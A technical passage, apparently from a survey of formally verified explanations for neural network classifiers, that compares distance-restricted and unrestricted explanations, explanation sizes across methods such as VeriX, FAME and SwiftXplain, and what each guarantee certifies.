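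This test is much stricter than the Anchors guarantee that the class holds with high probability, so an anchor can meet that guarantee and still fail the test. If the 1,000 replacements are independent, an anchor that holds for each with 99.9% probability has only a 37% chance of holding for all of them. At 99%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The test also allows larger changes than VeriX's proof covers. The replacements can change a pixel from black to white, while the proof covers changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. It covers every possible change within those limits, which no number of samples can do, but none outside them. The experiment therefore shows that anchors have exceptions, but VeriX explanations might also fail if the background were replaced. Ruling that out would require a radius of 100%, so that the proof includes all replacements.

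### One digit at many radii

Wu and colleagues did use a radius of 100% in one figure, which shows explanations for a single digit "0" at radii from 100% down to 5%. At 100% the explanation is unrestricted. As the radius shrinks, more pixels become free, and at 1% all of them are. The digit is therefore ε-robust at 1%. Its explanation at 5% is not empty, so the nearest adversarial example lies at a radius between 1% and 5%.

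In the picture, each explanation lies inside those for larger radii. This nesting is not guaranteed when the loop runs afresh at each radius, so it is risky to read the picture as a ranking in which the pixels that stay fixed at smaller radii matter more. The loop can use the same order every time, because the ranking by deletion or reversal does not depend on ε, but even this does not guarantee nesting.

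For the three-feature classifier, the loop processed the features in the same order at both radii but returned {1} at ε = 0.8 and {2, 3} at ε = 0.45. By contrast, the linear model's explanations are always nested if the loop starts with the feature that has the smallest weight.

Starting with the largest radius and searching for each new explanation within the previous one guarantees that the explanations are nested. But the picture shows only one of possibly many nested series, and checking the pixels in another order could free them in a different sequence.

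### Estimating an aircraft's position

Wu and colleagues tested numerical predictions on TaxiNet, a task in which a network helps keep an aircraft on a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, which the system crops and shrinks to 27 × 54 gray pixels. From each picture, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline, and a controller steers using this estimate. The network is fully connected with 30 ReLUs, and its estimates are off by 0.824 meters on average.

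Here δ is a distance in meters. If the estimate is 2 meters and δ is 0.5, the explanation guarantees that the estimate stays between 1.5 and 2.5 meters as long as the fixed pixels keep their values and no free pixel changes by more than ε, which was 5% in this experiment. A counterfactual is an image within the same limits for which the estimate changes by more than 0.5 meters.

The tolerance δ limits how far the network's estimate can move from its estimate for the original picture, so a small δ shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate. If δ is 0.5 meters and the original estimate is already wrong by 0.8 meters, the estimate for a changed picture can be wrong by up to 1.3 meters without violating the guarantee.

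A classifier's output changes when it predicts a different class, but for a numerical output the user has to choose how large a change counts, δ. If δ is very small, almost every pixel that influences the estimate must be fixed, and if it is large enough, the explanation is empty. Whether a picture counts as ε-robust therefore depends on δ as well as ε. A sensible δ would come from the controller, for example the largest shift in the estimate that still leads to safe steering. Wu and colleagues do not give the δ they used for their taxiway pictures, so the pictures show which pixels the loop fixed but not how stable the estimate is when those pixels stay fixed.

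If no single tolerance is an obvious choice, a user could compute explanations for several. An explanation for a small δ is also sufficient for a larger one, so the loop can start from that explanation and try to free more pixels.

The fixed pixels in the taxiway pictures mostly follow the painted lines. They trace the outline of the more distant line and cover much of the centerline, which makes sense for a network that estimates the distance to the centerline. The explanations also include an area at the bottom middle of the picture, which Wu and colleagues suggest matters because the centerline may be present or absent there. The absence of a line there also affects the estimate, just as the black pixels around a digit affect its classification.

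## How large are the explanations in experiments?

In experiments on neural networks, unrestricted explanations contain about 60% of the features on average. For distance-restricted explanations of images, the average ranges from under a tenth of the pixels to about two-thirds. Most of these figures come from different networks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the restriction. Experiments that change only the radius on the same network come closer to isolating it.

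### Without a restriction

Ignatiev and colleagues explained every sample in 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features each. The average minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features. Dataset averages ranged from 28.5%, for congressional votes, to about 87%, for types of glass. Within one 14-feature dataset, explanations ranged from a single feature to all 14.

The deletion loop can miss smaller explanations, but this is only a small part of why its explanations are long. Ignatiev and colleagues also found minimum explanations for nine of the datasets. These averaged 53% of the features, compared with 58% for the deletion loop's explanations.

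On images of two digits, the average of 64% is about 501 pixels, and individual averages ranged from 46% to 80%. The search for a minimum explanation never finished within an hour, so nobody knows how much smaller these explanations could have been. The loop went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, which freed pixels at the top of the image and kept those at the bottom.

In a footnote about search algorithms, Izza and colleagues later wrote that unrestricted explanations often include as much as 65% to 75% of the features. The footnote gives no measurements, but the figure roughly fits the earlier results. Research on unrestricted explanations continues, for example in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), where each free feature can take any value between its lower and upper limits.

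### Inside a ball

Izza and colleagues measured distance-restricted explanations on six image networks to test SwiftXplain, an algorithm that runs many verifier calls in parallel. SwiftXplain orders the features and looks for the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient when fixed. The last feature of that stretch must stay fixed, and all later features become free. The algorithm then repeats the search on the features before that last one. With dozens of processors, it can test dozens of possible end points at once.

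When few features are left, the algorithm switches to another test, in which it tries to free each feature in a group separately, again in parallel. If every attempt produces a counterexample, the whole group belongs in the explanation.

The table gives average sizes in pixels for 25 random images per network, with l∞ radii. The last column uses the SwiftXplain sizes.

| Network | Radius | Deletion loop | SwiftXplain | Share of image |
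|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 0.025 | 177 | 180 | 23% |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 231 | 229 | 29% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.08 | timeout | 116 | 15% |
| Signs, fully connected | 0.02 | 448 | 447 | 44% |
| Signs, small convolutional | 0.003 | 309 | 313 | 31% |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.003 | timeout | 174 | 17% |

The two methods find explanations of almost the same size, and neither searches for the smallest possible explanation. On the networks marked "timeout", the deletion loop did not finish any image within four hours. SwiftXplain took 74 minutes on average for the signs and 86 for the digits, but it ran on 60 processor cores, while the loop had two.

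Even within this table, few rows are comparable. For example, the sizes 177 and 231 come from different networks at different radii. The two digit-recognition networks at radius 0.08 are easier to compare because both were explained with SwiftXplain. The convolutional network's explanations are half as long, so the choice of network can affect explanation size as much as any other factor.

### Why 64% and 15% are not a fair comparison

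The gap between the 64% for unrestricted digit explanations and the 15% to 29% in the table does not measure the effect of the ball alone, because the networks and the pixel ordering also changed. The earlier networks were tiny and distinguished only two digits. The later ones distinguished ten, and the largest had about 10,000 neurons. Having more classes to rule out tends to make explanations longer. Izza and colleagues also ordered the pixels by sensitivity, as VeriX does, which tends to make explanations shorter.

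The model alone can greatly affect the size of an explanation. Shih and colleagues explained a Bayesian network classifier's decision on the voting record of one member of Congress, which contained 16 votes. The smallest explanations for that classifier contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues later trained four neural networks on the same data, and the explanations they found for the same record contained three to five votes. All of these explanations were unrestricted.

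On a single network, the minimum size can never fall as the radius grows. What experiments have to show is how fast it rises.

### One network at several radii

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports such a series for a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons:

| Radius | Average size in pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59.4 | 8% |
| 0.008 | 87.5 | 11% |
| 0.009 | 119.0 | 15% |
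| 0.010 | 153.2 | 20% |
| 0.011 | 187.0 | 24% |
| 0.012 | 219.5 | 28% |

From the smallest radius to the largest, the radius grows by 71% and the average explanation size almost quadruples. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, these radii are just under two steps and about three steps. An explanation's size is therefore hard to interpret without its radius. Sizes also vary a lot between images. At the smallest radius, the standard deviation is 95.6 pixels, more than the average, which suggests that many explanations were tiny or empty while a few were very large.

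The order in which the loop takes the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. At radius 0.010, explanations averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order and 231 when the loop took the pixels in sequence. Ignatiev and colleagues used this kind of sequence, so their 64% would probably have been lower with a better order.

Time limits can also distort explanation sizes. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges similar neurons to get a smaller network that is easier to verify, and restores neurons where the small network is too imprecise. On the digit network, it left an average of 204 pixels fixed after 100 seconds, compared with 409 for the ordinary loop in the same time. This difference reflects speed, since both methods would reach the same explanation with enough time.

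For tabular data, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, varied the radius over a much wider range. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

> score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ), with class 1 if the score is at least 0.

This structure makes minimum explanations practical to compute. Under l∞, each free feature can lower the score by some largest amount, whatever the other features do. As with a linear model, freeing the features with the smallest amounts first therefore gives a minimum explanation. Average minimum sizes were:

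| Radius | Breast cancer (30 features) | Credit (20 features) | FICO HELOC (23 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0 | too few cases | too few cases |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The sizes roughly double from radius 0.1 to 0.5. They are minimum sizes, so they do not depend on feature order. They probably understate the growth, because Bassan and colleagues left out trivial cases, such as explanations that contained every feature. Leaving out full explanations lowers the averages at large radii, and leaving out empty ones raises them at small radii. The results also do not cover the unrestricted case, since a radius of 0.5 does not generally reach every possible value.

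These models also show how much larger a minimal explanation can be than a minimum one. On the FICO HELOC creditworthiness data, the minimum explanation at radius 0.5 had 5.6 features on average. The deletion loop's explanations averaged 9.5 features when it used a sensitivity order and 15.6 when it took the features in their listed order.

Smaller sets are better only if they carry the same guarantee. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the average set size on the same data fell to 3.0 features. A verifier could confirm only about a quarter of these sets as sufficient.

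### A better order for the pixels

VeriX+ uses the perturbation ball to choose the order in which it tries to free pixels. It lets each pixel vary by up to ε while holding the others fixed, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the bound is high, the pixel can't lower the score much on its own, so the loop tries to free it early.

Wu and colleagues compared this with the original VeriX order on the first 100 test images of three collections, including CIFAR10, which contains small color photographs of animals and vehicles. The radius was 5% for digits and 1% for the others.

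| Network | Pixels per image | Original order | New order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
| Signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| Signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 1,024 | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 1,024 | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

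This comparison is fair because only the order changes between columns. The original explanations of signs contained more than half of the image, so much of their length came from the method rather than from the network or the ball.

Replacing the loop with QuickXplain also shortens explanations, but mainly when the order is poor. On the convolutional sign network, it reduced the average size from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels with the original order, but only from 355.8 to 355.3 with the new one.

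Binary search returns the same explanation as the loop in less time. Together with the new order and the ranking of rival classes, it reduced the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds on the convolutional sign network and from 439 to 42 seconds on the convolutional digit network.

### What the averages leave out

The VeriX+ averages exclude ε-robust images, whose explanations are empty. This matters most when the number of such images changes, as it does with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a network harder to fool.

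Wu and colleagues trained a second version of their fully connected digit network this way, replacing a random half of the images with attacked versions after each pass through the training data. They then explained 300 images for each combination of network, image type and outcome. They made the attacked test images by attacking a different network, so that neither version had an advantage.

| Images | Prediction | Normal training: ε-robust | Normal training: size | Adversarial training: ε-robust | Adversarial training: size |
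|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | correct | 4% | 177.2 | 52.3% | 128.2 |
| Original | wrong | 0.3% | 398.9 | 2% | 311.1 |
| Attacked | correct | 0% | 466.3 | 6.7% | 298.6 |
| Attacked | wrong | 0% | 562.1 | 0.3% | 536.4 |

For correctly classified original images, the average explanation size falls 28%, from 177.2 to 128.2 pixels. These averages exclude ε-robust images, so the first covers 96% of the images and the second fewer than half. If we count ε-robust images as having explanations of size 0, the averages are about 170 and 61 pixels, a fall of 64%.

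Leaving empty explanations out of an average can reverse a trend. Suppose four images have explanations of 50, 100, 150 and 300 pixels, an average of 150. After training, the sizes are 0, 0, 100 and 250. Every explanation has become smaller, but the average of the two nonempty ones has risen to 175. The same problem arises when a study compares radii, because more images are ε-robust at a small radius.

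Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps the network identify the pixels that hold the key information, so it can rely on fewer of them. A simpler reason for the result is that adversarial training makes the output less sensitive to small changes, which lets the loop free more pixels, whether or not the remaining ones mean anything to a person.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar images

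On the normally trained network, explanations of wrong predictions were more than twice as long as those of correct ones (398.9 pixels against 177.2). This is probably because misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can alter the output, so few pixels can be left free to vary.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an explanation's size can help detect wrong predictions. They collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each for digits and traffic signs, and trained a simple classifier on 700 of each 1,000. It used the explanation's size and the network's confidence to judge a new case by the most similar training cases. On the remaining 300 cases, it was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for signs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues describe size alone as competitive with confidence.

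Errors are much rarer in practice than in this balanced test. The digit network is wrong on about 6% of ordinary test images. If the detector were right 82% of the time on both correct and wrong predictions, it would flag about 51 of the 62 errors in 1,000 images and also 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged predictions would be wrong.

Explanation size worked better for detecting images unlike anything in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested the convolutional digit network on 300 digits, 300 CIFAR10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the photographs and signs and converting them to gray. They measured the separation by AUROC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger explanation than a random digit. It was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the signs, both higher than the AUROC for the network's confidence.

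These images are easy to tell from digits by other means, since most of a digit image is black. That difference may also contribute to the result. With a radius of 5%, a black pixel can only get brighter, by up to 0.05, while a gray pixel can also get darker by the same amount, so the ball around a gray photograph allows more changes than the ball around a digit. A test with unfamiliar images that also have black backgrounds, such as handwritten letters, would show how much of the signal remains.

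A large explanation is a sign that the decision is fragile near the input, and fragile decisions are wrong more often. But any size threshold for a warning applies only to one network, radius and pixel order, because changing any of these can change explanation sizes by a third or more. Computing an explanation also takes an average of 42 seconds per digit on the convolutional network, whereas the network's confidence needs no extra computation. And a small explanation does not prove that a prediction is right. On the adversarially trained network, 2% of the misclassified original digits had empty explanations because they were ε-robust.

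## What remains of the guarantee when the verifier cannot decide?

If the deletion loop keeps a feature fixed when the verifier cannot decide whether it can be freed, the explanation is still guaranteed within the perturbation ball but may not be minimal. If the loop frees the feature without a proof, the guarantee is lost, even if nobody has found a counterexample.

A check usually goes undecided because the verifier reaches its time limit or its bounds are too loose. Bassan and colleagues add that even complete verifiers often have numerical tolerances, which can make answers very close to the decision boundary unreliable.

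### One loop, three ways of checking

The two-input network used earlier gives class 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ > 0, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.3). The class of the input (0.6, 0.6) stays the same throughout any l∞ ball around it with a radius below 0.2. Suppose the loop tries to free x₁ first and then x₂.

At ε = 0.18, the loop first checks whether it can free x₁ while x₂ stays fixed. In this case h₁ is at least 0.22 and h₂ is always off, so interval arithmetic proves that the class holds, and the loop frees x₁. With both features free, interval arithmetic cannot decide, as the earlier calculation showed, so the loop keeps x₂ fixed and returns {2}. This set is sufficient but not minimal, because a complete verifier would also free x₂ and return the empty set.

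The result {2} also does not indicate that the input is ε-robust. A nonempty explanation proves that the ball contains an adversarial example only when the verifier is complete.

A crude attack could replace the verifier by trying 100 random points and freeing the feature if none of them changes the class. At ε = 0.18, the loop would return the empty set, which is correct but unproved. At ε = 0.22, the ball contains points where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.8, such as (0.38, 0.38), which get class 0. They make up only 0.4% of the ball, so 100 random points miss them all about two times in three. When that happens, the loop frees both features and wrongly reports that nothing in the ball can change the class.

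| Method of checking | ε = 0.18 | ε = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | empty set, proved | {2}, proved minimal |
| Interval arithmetic | {2}, sufficient but not minimal | {2}, sufficient, minimality unproved |
| 100 random points | empty set, unproved | usually the empty set, which is wrong |

A better attack would easily find the corner at (0.38, 0.38), but on a large network no attack is certain to find every counterexample. Attacks are still useful because any counterexample they find proves that the feature must stay fixed at that step.

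*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports how often a verifier confirmed that feature sets chosen by sampling were sufficient. It tested Anchors and SIS, another method that looks for nearly sufficient sets, on 100 images from each collection. The verifier confirmed 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets for digits, 17% and 6% for traffic signs, and 3% and 0% for CIFAR10 photographs. Some of the unconfirmed sets may also be sufficient, because the verifier uses approximate bounds.

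### Bounds without a search

Wu and colleagues measured how undecided checks affect explanation size and computation time by running VeriX with DeepPoly, an incomplete analysis. DeepPoly bounds each unit from above and below with linear functions and never splits undecided units into cases. The table gives average explanation sizes in pixels, with times in brackets.

| Images | Radius | Complete verifier | DeepPoly |
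|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5% | 180.6 (175 s) | 330.8 (106 s) |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357.0 (854 s) | 385.2 (858 s) |

The digit explanations grew by 83% and the sign explanations by only 8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the radius. At a radius of 5%, a precise answer often requires a complete search, while at 0.5% the bounds are usually enough. This also explains why DeepPoly saved no time on signs, where the complete verifier rarely had to search. But the two rows come from different networks, so the radius may not be the only cause.

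Linear bounds are tighter when the radius is smaller. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper bound is the straight line from 0 at l to u at u. The line is furthest above the true output when the input is 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the interval's width. Units that are always on or always off add no error. A smaller ball therefore reduces the error because it leaves fewer units that could be either on or off, and narrows the input intervals of those that remain.

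Both effects appear in the two-input network when both features are free. Up to ε = 0.15, neither unit is undecided, and the lower bound on the score is exact at 0.4 − 2ε. Beyond that, h₂ is undecided and the linear bound becomes 0.7 − 4ε, with an error of 2ε − 0.3 that grows with the radius. Linear bounds can prove that the class holds for radii below 0.175, interval arithmetic for radii below about 0.167, and a complete verifier for all radii below 0.2.

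In a deep network, errors in one layer widen the intervals in the next. The intervals are widest over the whole domain. Bound propagation might still prove the first few checks there, when only a few pixels are free, but most later checks would probably be inconclusive, and the loop would keep almost the entire image. Used alone, bound propagation is therefore much better suited to distance-restricted explanations than to unrestricted ones.

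The choice of verifier can affect explanation size more than the order in which pixels are processed. Digit explanations averaged 294.2 pixels with a complete verifier and a random order, compared with 330.8 with DeepPoly and the sensitivity order. With DeepPoly and a random order, they averaged 467.4 pixels, or 60% of the image.

DeepPoly can handle much larger networks. At a radius of 3%, Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs and a sign network with 106,416. An explanation took about half an hour for a digit and almost two and a half hours for a sign. They do not give the sizes of these explanations, but say the digit examples look larger than those from a complete verifier. The times show only that the loop can finish on such networks, since it would finish even if most checks ended without an answer.

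### Freeing many pixels at once

The loop uses DeepPoly only to learn whether a check succeeds, but the linear bounds contain more information. FAME, the method introduced in *FAME*, uses them to free many features together. For each rival class i, the bounds limit how far its score can exceed that of the current class c:

> fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ over all free features j.

Here bᵢ is the value of the bound at the original input, and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add within its interval. If the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival, all these features can be free at the same time.

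Proving separately that each feature can be freed does not prove that they can all be freed together. At ε = 0.22, either feature of the two-input network can be free while the other is fixed, but not both. Fixing several features at once is safe, however, if each has its own counterexample for the same set of free features, because freeing more features later cannot remove those counterexamples.

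Freeing as many features as possible is a knapsack problem. The budget for rival i is −bᵢ, and freeing feature j uses cᵢⱼ of it. An exact solution can be slow, so FAME greedily picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest.

Suppose there are two rivals, with budgets of 10 and 20, and three pixels that use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of those budgets when freed. The largest shares of either budget that the pixels use are 40%, 70% and 30%, respectively. The rule frees the third pixel and then the first, which together use (5, 11). Freeing the second as well would raise the use of the first budget to 12, which exceeds its limit of 10, so the second pixel stays fixed.

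The bounds must hold for every allowed change to the freed features, but bounds computed over the whole ball are often too loose to show that any feature can be freed. FAME therefore computes them over a smaller region, where at most m features can change in addition to those already freed. It frees at most m features, recomputes the bounds and repeats. At the end it tests the remaining features one by one.

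*FAME* calls the result an abstract minimal explanation and states that its minimality is relative to the verifier. The claim can have four strengths:

- No single remaining feature can be freed according to the bounds. FAME always achieves this.
- No larger set that contains the free features passes the check. The proof of this requires FAME to find the largest possible batch at every step, which the greedy rule does not ensure.
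- The explanation is minimal for the network itself. Proving this requires a complete verifier.
- The explanation is minimum, so no smaller one exists.

*FAME* gives an example meant to separate the first two levels, in which two features fail the check separately but pass it together. This would require one of them to have a negative cost cᵢⱼ, which the definition rules out. The two levels can differ only if the bounds change between checks.

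To reach the third level, FAME uses attacks to identify pixels that must stay fixed and gives the rest to VeriX+ with a complete verifier. The table shows average explanation sizes in pixels at a radius of 5% for digits and 1% for signs.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 (14 s) | 225.1 (9 s) | 224.4 (14 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 (57 s) | 122.1 (6 s) | 113.5 (34 s) |
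| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56 s) | 332.7 (5 s) | 332.7 (9 s) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185 s) | 322.4 (7 s) | 322.4 (138 s) |

The complete verifier removed fewer than nine pixels on average from FAME's explanations, so the bounds alone had already produced nearly minimal sets. But these networks have only 20 ReLUs each, so errors have little chance to build up. On three of the four networks, the sets from bounds alone were smaller than those from VeriX+, which are minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible.

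The comparison on digits depends on how well VeriX+ performed in these tests. Wu, Li and colleagues had reported that VeriX+ explanations averaged 179.5 and 100.8 pixels on digit networks at the same radius, and *FAME* takes its networks from their work. FAME's digit explanations are longer than those averages. Its gain in speed is clearer, at least for explanations that need not be minimal for the network itself.

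FAME also explained ResNet-2B, a CIFAR10 network with a few thousand ReLUs and shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. VeriX+ with a complete verifier ran out of time or memory on this network. At a radius of 2/255, one round of FAME freed only about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes. *FAME* reports only 241 free pixels for the full procedure, although the last step should only be able to add to the 476. Depending on which figure is right, the average explanation contains 548 or 783 pixels, and nobody knows how many of them are necessary.

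### Starting with a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons to make the network smaller without losing the guarantee. Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1 and another's between 0.8 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their joint contribution then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The smaller network drops both neurons and adds this interval to the next layer.

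The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original output. If the current class wins throughout the range, it also wins in the original network, so the loop can safely free the feature. If the check fails, the method runs the counterexample on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise, the merging caused the failure, and the method restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

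The smaller networks are much faster to check. For traffic signs, a query took an average of 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The method reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 for signs.

Restoring neurons gradually works better than choosing one size in advance. After 100 seconds on digits, the explanation still contained 507 pixels when the network was fixed at 10% of its neurons, because that network was too imprecise to free more. At 90%, 373 pixels remained because the checks were slow. The best fixed size tested, 50%, left 286 pixels, while the gradual method left 204.

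*Explaining, Fast and Slow* proves that the final explanation is minimal and identical to the one from the ordinary loop, assuming the check is exact once all the neurons are restored. But the experiments used CORA, a verifier that computes a region containing all possible outputs rather than the exact set. If that region is too large even for the full network, a feature can stay fixed although no counterexample exists. The explanation is still sufficient, but it is known to be minimal only if every fixed feature has a real counterexample.

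The CIFAR10 network in these tests has a layer with about 4.2 million weights, far more than the networks that complete methods usually explain have. The tests used a perturbation radius of only 0.001 for this network because it was not very robust. This radius is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the ball around an input image contains no other image that an ordinary image file could store.

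### Fixed, free or undecided

In the ordinary loop, a timeout has the same effect as a counterexample, so the final explanation does not show which features are known to matter. De Palma and colleagues found that this becomes a serious problem on large networks. They explained images for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. The loop found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was there because the verifier had not decided its case.

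The features fall into three groups. Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can be free, counterfactuals are those for which it has found a counterexample, and unknowns are those it could not decide. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. During the remaining checks, however, the unknowns may vary along with the invariants, which gives the search a larger region where counterexamples are easier to find.

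De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network with nine input features. In the ordinary loop, the verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can be free and finds a counterexample for feature 6. It times out on feature 7, which stays fixed. It then proves that feature 8 can be free and times out on feature 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. In the new version, feature 7 is marked unknown and can vary in later checks. The verifier now finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 undecided.

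When the verifier cannot decide, the explanation is still sufficient, because the verifier has proved that the class holds when only the invariants vary. The class can change if any one counterfactual is freed along with all the features that are not counterfactuals. The counterfactuals alone are therefore either a minimal explanation or not sufficient, but the verifier cannot determine which.

De Palma and colleagues call the result verifier-optimal. By their definition, the verifier must be unable to prove the class if any one feature in the explanation is added to the invariants. The nine-feature example does not meet this condition, since the verifier had already proved that feature 8 can be free along with features 1 to 5. The procedure can therefore return an explanation even when the same verifier could justify a smaller one. With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, so the result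 is an ordinary minimal explanation.

In practice the extra length is small. The table compares the two versions on convolutional networks, with average sizes in pixels.

| Images | ReLUs, about | Radius | Ordinary loop | With three groups | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 25,000 | 0.25 | 247.8 (45 min) | 254.7 (10 min) | 160.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 25,000 | 8/255 | 461.0 (150 min) | 462.1 (19 min) | 210.4 |
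| Digits | 230,000 | 0.25 | 452.0 (239 min) | 456.7 (74 min) | 207.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 230,000 | 16/255 | 730.7 (425 min) | 733.3 (109 min) | 467.0 |

The new version was about three to eight times as fast, and between 45% and 64% of the pixels in its explanations had a counterexample. The averages cover ten images for the smaller networks and only three for the larger ones.

Part of the improvement comes from a better attack, which starts from the point that came closest to changing the class in the previous check and varies only the newly freed pixels. On the larger digit network, this raised the average number of counterfactuals from 151 to 196. Reusing case splits from earlier checks helped on small networks but made little difference here. With so many ReLUs, a split that helps in one check is unlikely to help in the next.

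The network with 230,000 ReLUs has more than twice as many as the largest one Wu and colleagues explained with DeepPoly. But its explanations are long, containing 58% of the pixels for digits and 72% for CIFAR10. A stronger verifier might show that some of those pixels are unnecessary. The network was also easier to verify than most networks of its size, because it was trained to make its robustness provable. De Palma and colleagues describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications. In November 2026, Refaeli and colleagues wrote that every method for computing provably minimal explanations was still limited because verifiers could not handle state-of-the-art networks.

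## What does each guarantee certify about a decision?

An unrestricted explanation certifies that every possible input with the same values for the fixed features gets the same class. A distance-restricted explanation certifies this only for inputs that also lie within ε of the original one.

Anyone who knows the fixed values can use the unrestricted certificate as a rule. In the experiment with congressional voting records, three to five votes explained a member's classification, and the same network gives that classification to every other member who cast those votes the same way.

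Applying a restricted certificate also requires the original values of the free features, because the ball is centered on them. For the three-feature classifier with input (1, 1, 1) and an l∞ ball of radius 1, the explanation {1} guarantees class 1 if x₁ is 1 and both x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 2. It gives no information about the class of points outside the ball. The point (1, 4, 1), for example, shares the fixed value but has class 0, while other points outside the ball keep class 1.

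### How much of the space the ball covers

VeriX explanations of digits averaged about 181 of 784 pixels at a radius of 5%, which leaves 603 pixels free. Consider all images that share the 181 fixed pixels. In this slice of the input space, each free pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 1. In the ball, its interval is at most 0.1 wide, so the certified box fills at most

> 0.1⁶⁰³ = 10⁻⁶⁰³

of the slice. A pixel that is fully black or white can move in only one direction, so its interval is 0.05 wide. If all 603 free pixels were like that, the share would be about 10⁻⁷⁸⁵.

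If brightness has 256 levels, each free pixel can take at least 13 of them, so the box still contains more than 10⁶⁷¹ images. The slice contains about 10¹⁴⁵².

Wu and colleagues give the usual reply, that no camera would produce most of the images in the slice. An image picked from it at random would be 181 pixels of a digit surrounded by static. The reply is persuasive because the same 181 pixels would probably not be sufficient over the whole slice, and an unrestricted explanation would have to fix more pixels just to rule out changes in the static.

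But the slice also contains realistic images that the ball leaves out. The edge of a shadow or a leaf stuck to a traffic sign can change some pixels by far more than 5% and leave the rest unchanged. Most of the ball is also noise, though fainter than in the slice, because each free pixel varies independently of its neighbors. Neither region was designed to match the images that a camera produces.

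Another way to exclude impossible inputs is to state how the features depend on each other. Without these constraints, an unrestricted guarantee about a patient record has to cover impossible combinations, such as a 30-year-old patient born in 1940. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They discard the redundant ones by comparing coverage, the set of inputs that each explanation applies to. Such constraints are easier to write for tables than for images, because nobody has a formula for what a photograph can look like.

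### Mistakes that are easy to make

An empty explanation certifies that no change within the ball alters the class, but it gives no reason for the class. For example, images robustly classified as "2" and "7" have the same explanation, the empty set. Features can still matter when the explanation is empty. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier with two features. When x₁ is at most 1, the class is 1 if x₁ is at least about 0.695 and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 1), the explanation is empty at ε = 0.5 and {1} at ε = 0.7. The class depends on feature 1 in the same way at both radii, but only the larger ball reaches the threshold.

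A feature that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change at all in an l∞ ball with a radius below 1. The deletion loop therefore always frees it, however much it influences the decision. Suppose a bank's model scales income from 0 to 1 and approves a loan if

> income ≥ 0.4 + 0.5 × group,

where group is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1. An applicant with an income of 0.6 from group 0 gets the loan. Someone from group 1 would need an income of 0.9.

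| Region | Explanation |
|---|---|
| l∞ ball, ε = 0.1 | the empty set |
| l∞ ball, ε = 0.3 | {income} |
| all possible applicants | {income, group} |

At ε = 0.3, the explanation suggests that only income counted. Letting the verifier treat the attribute as a continuous number would not help, because at this radius the attribute could rise only to 0.3, which raises the required income to just 0.55.

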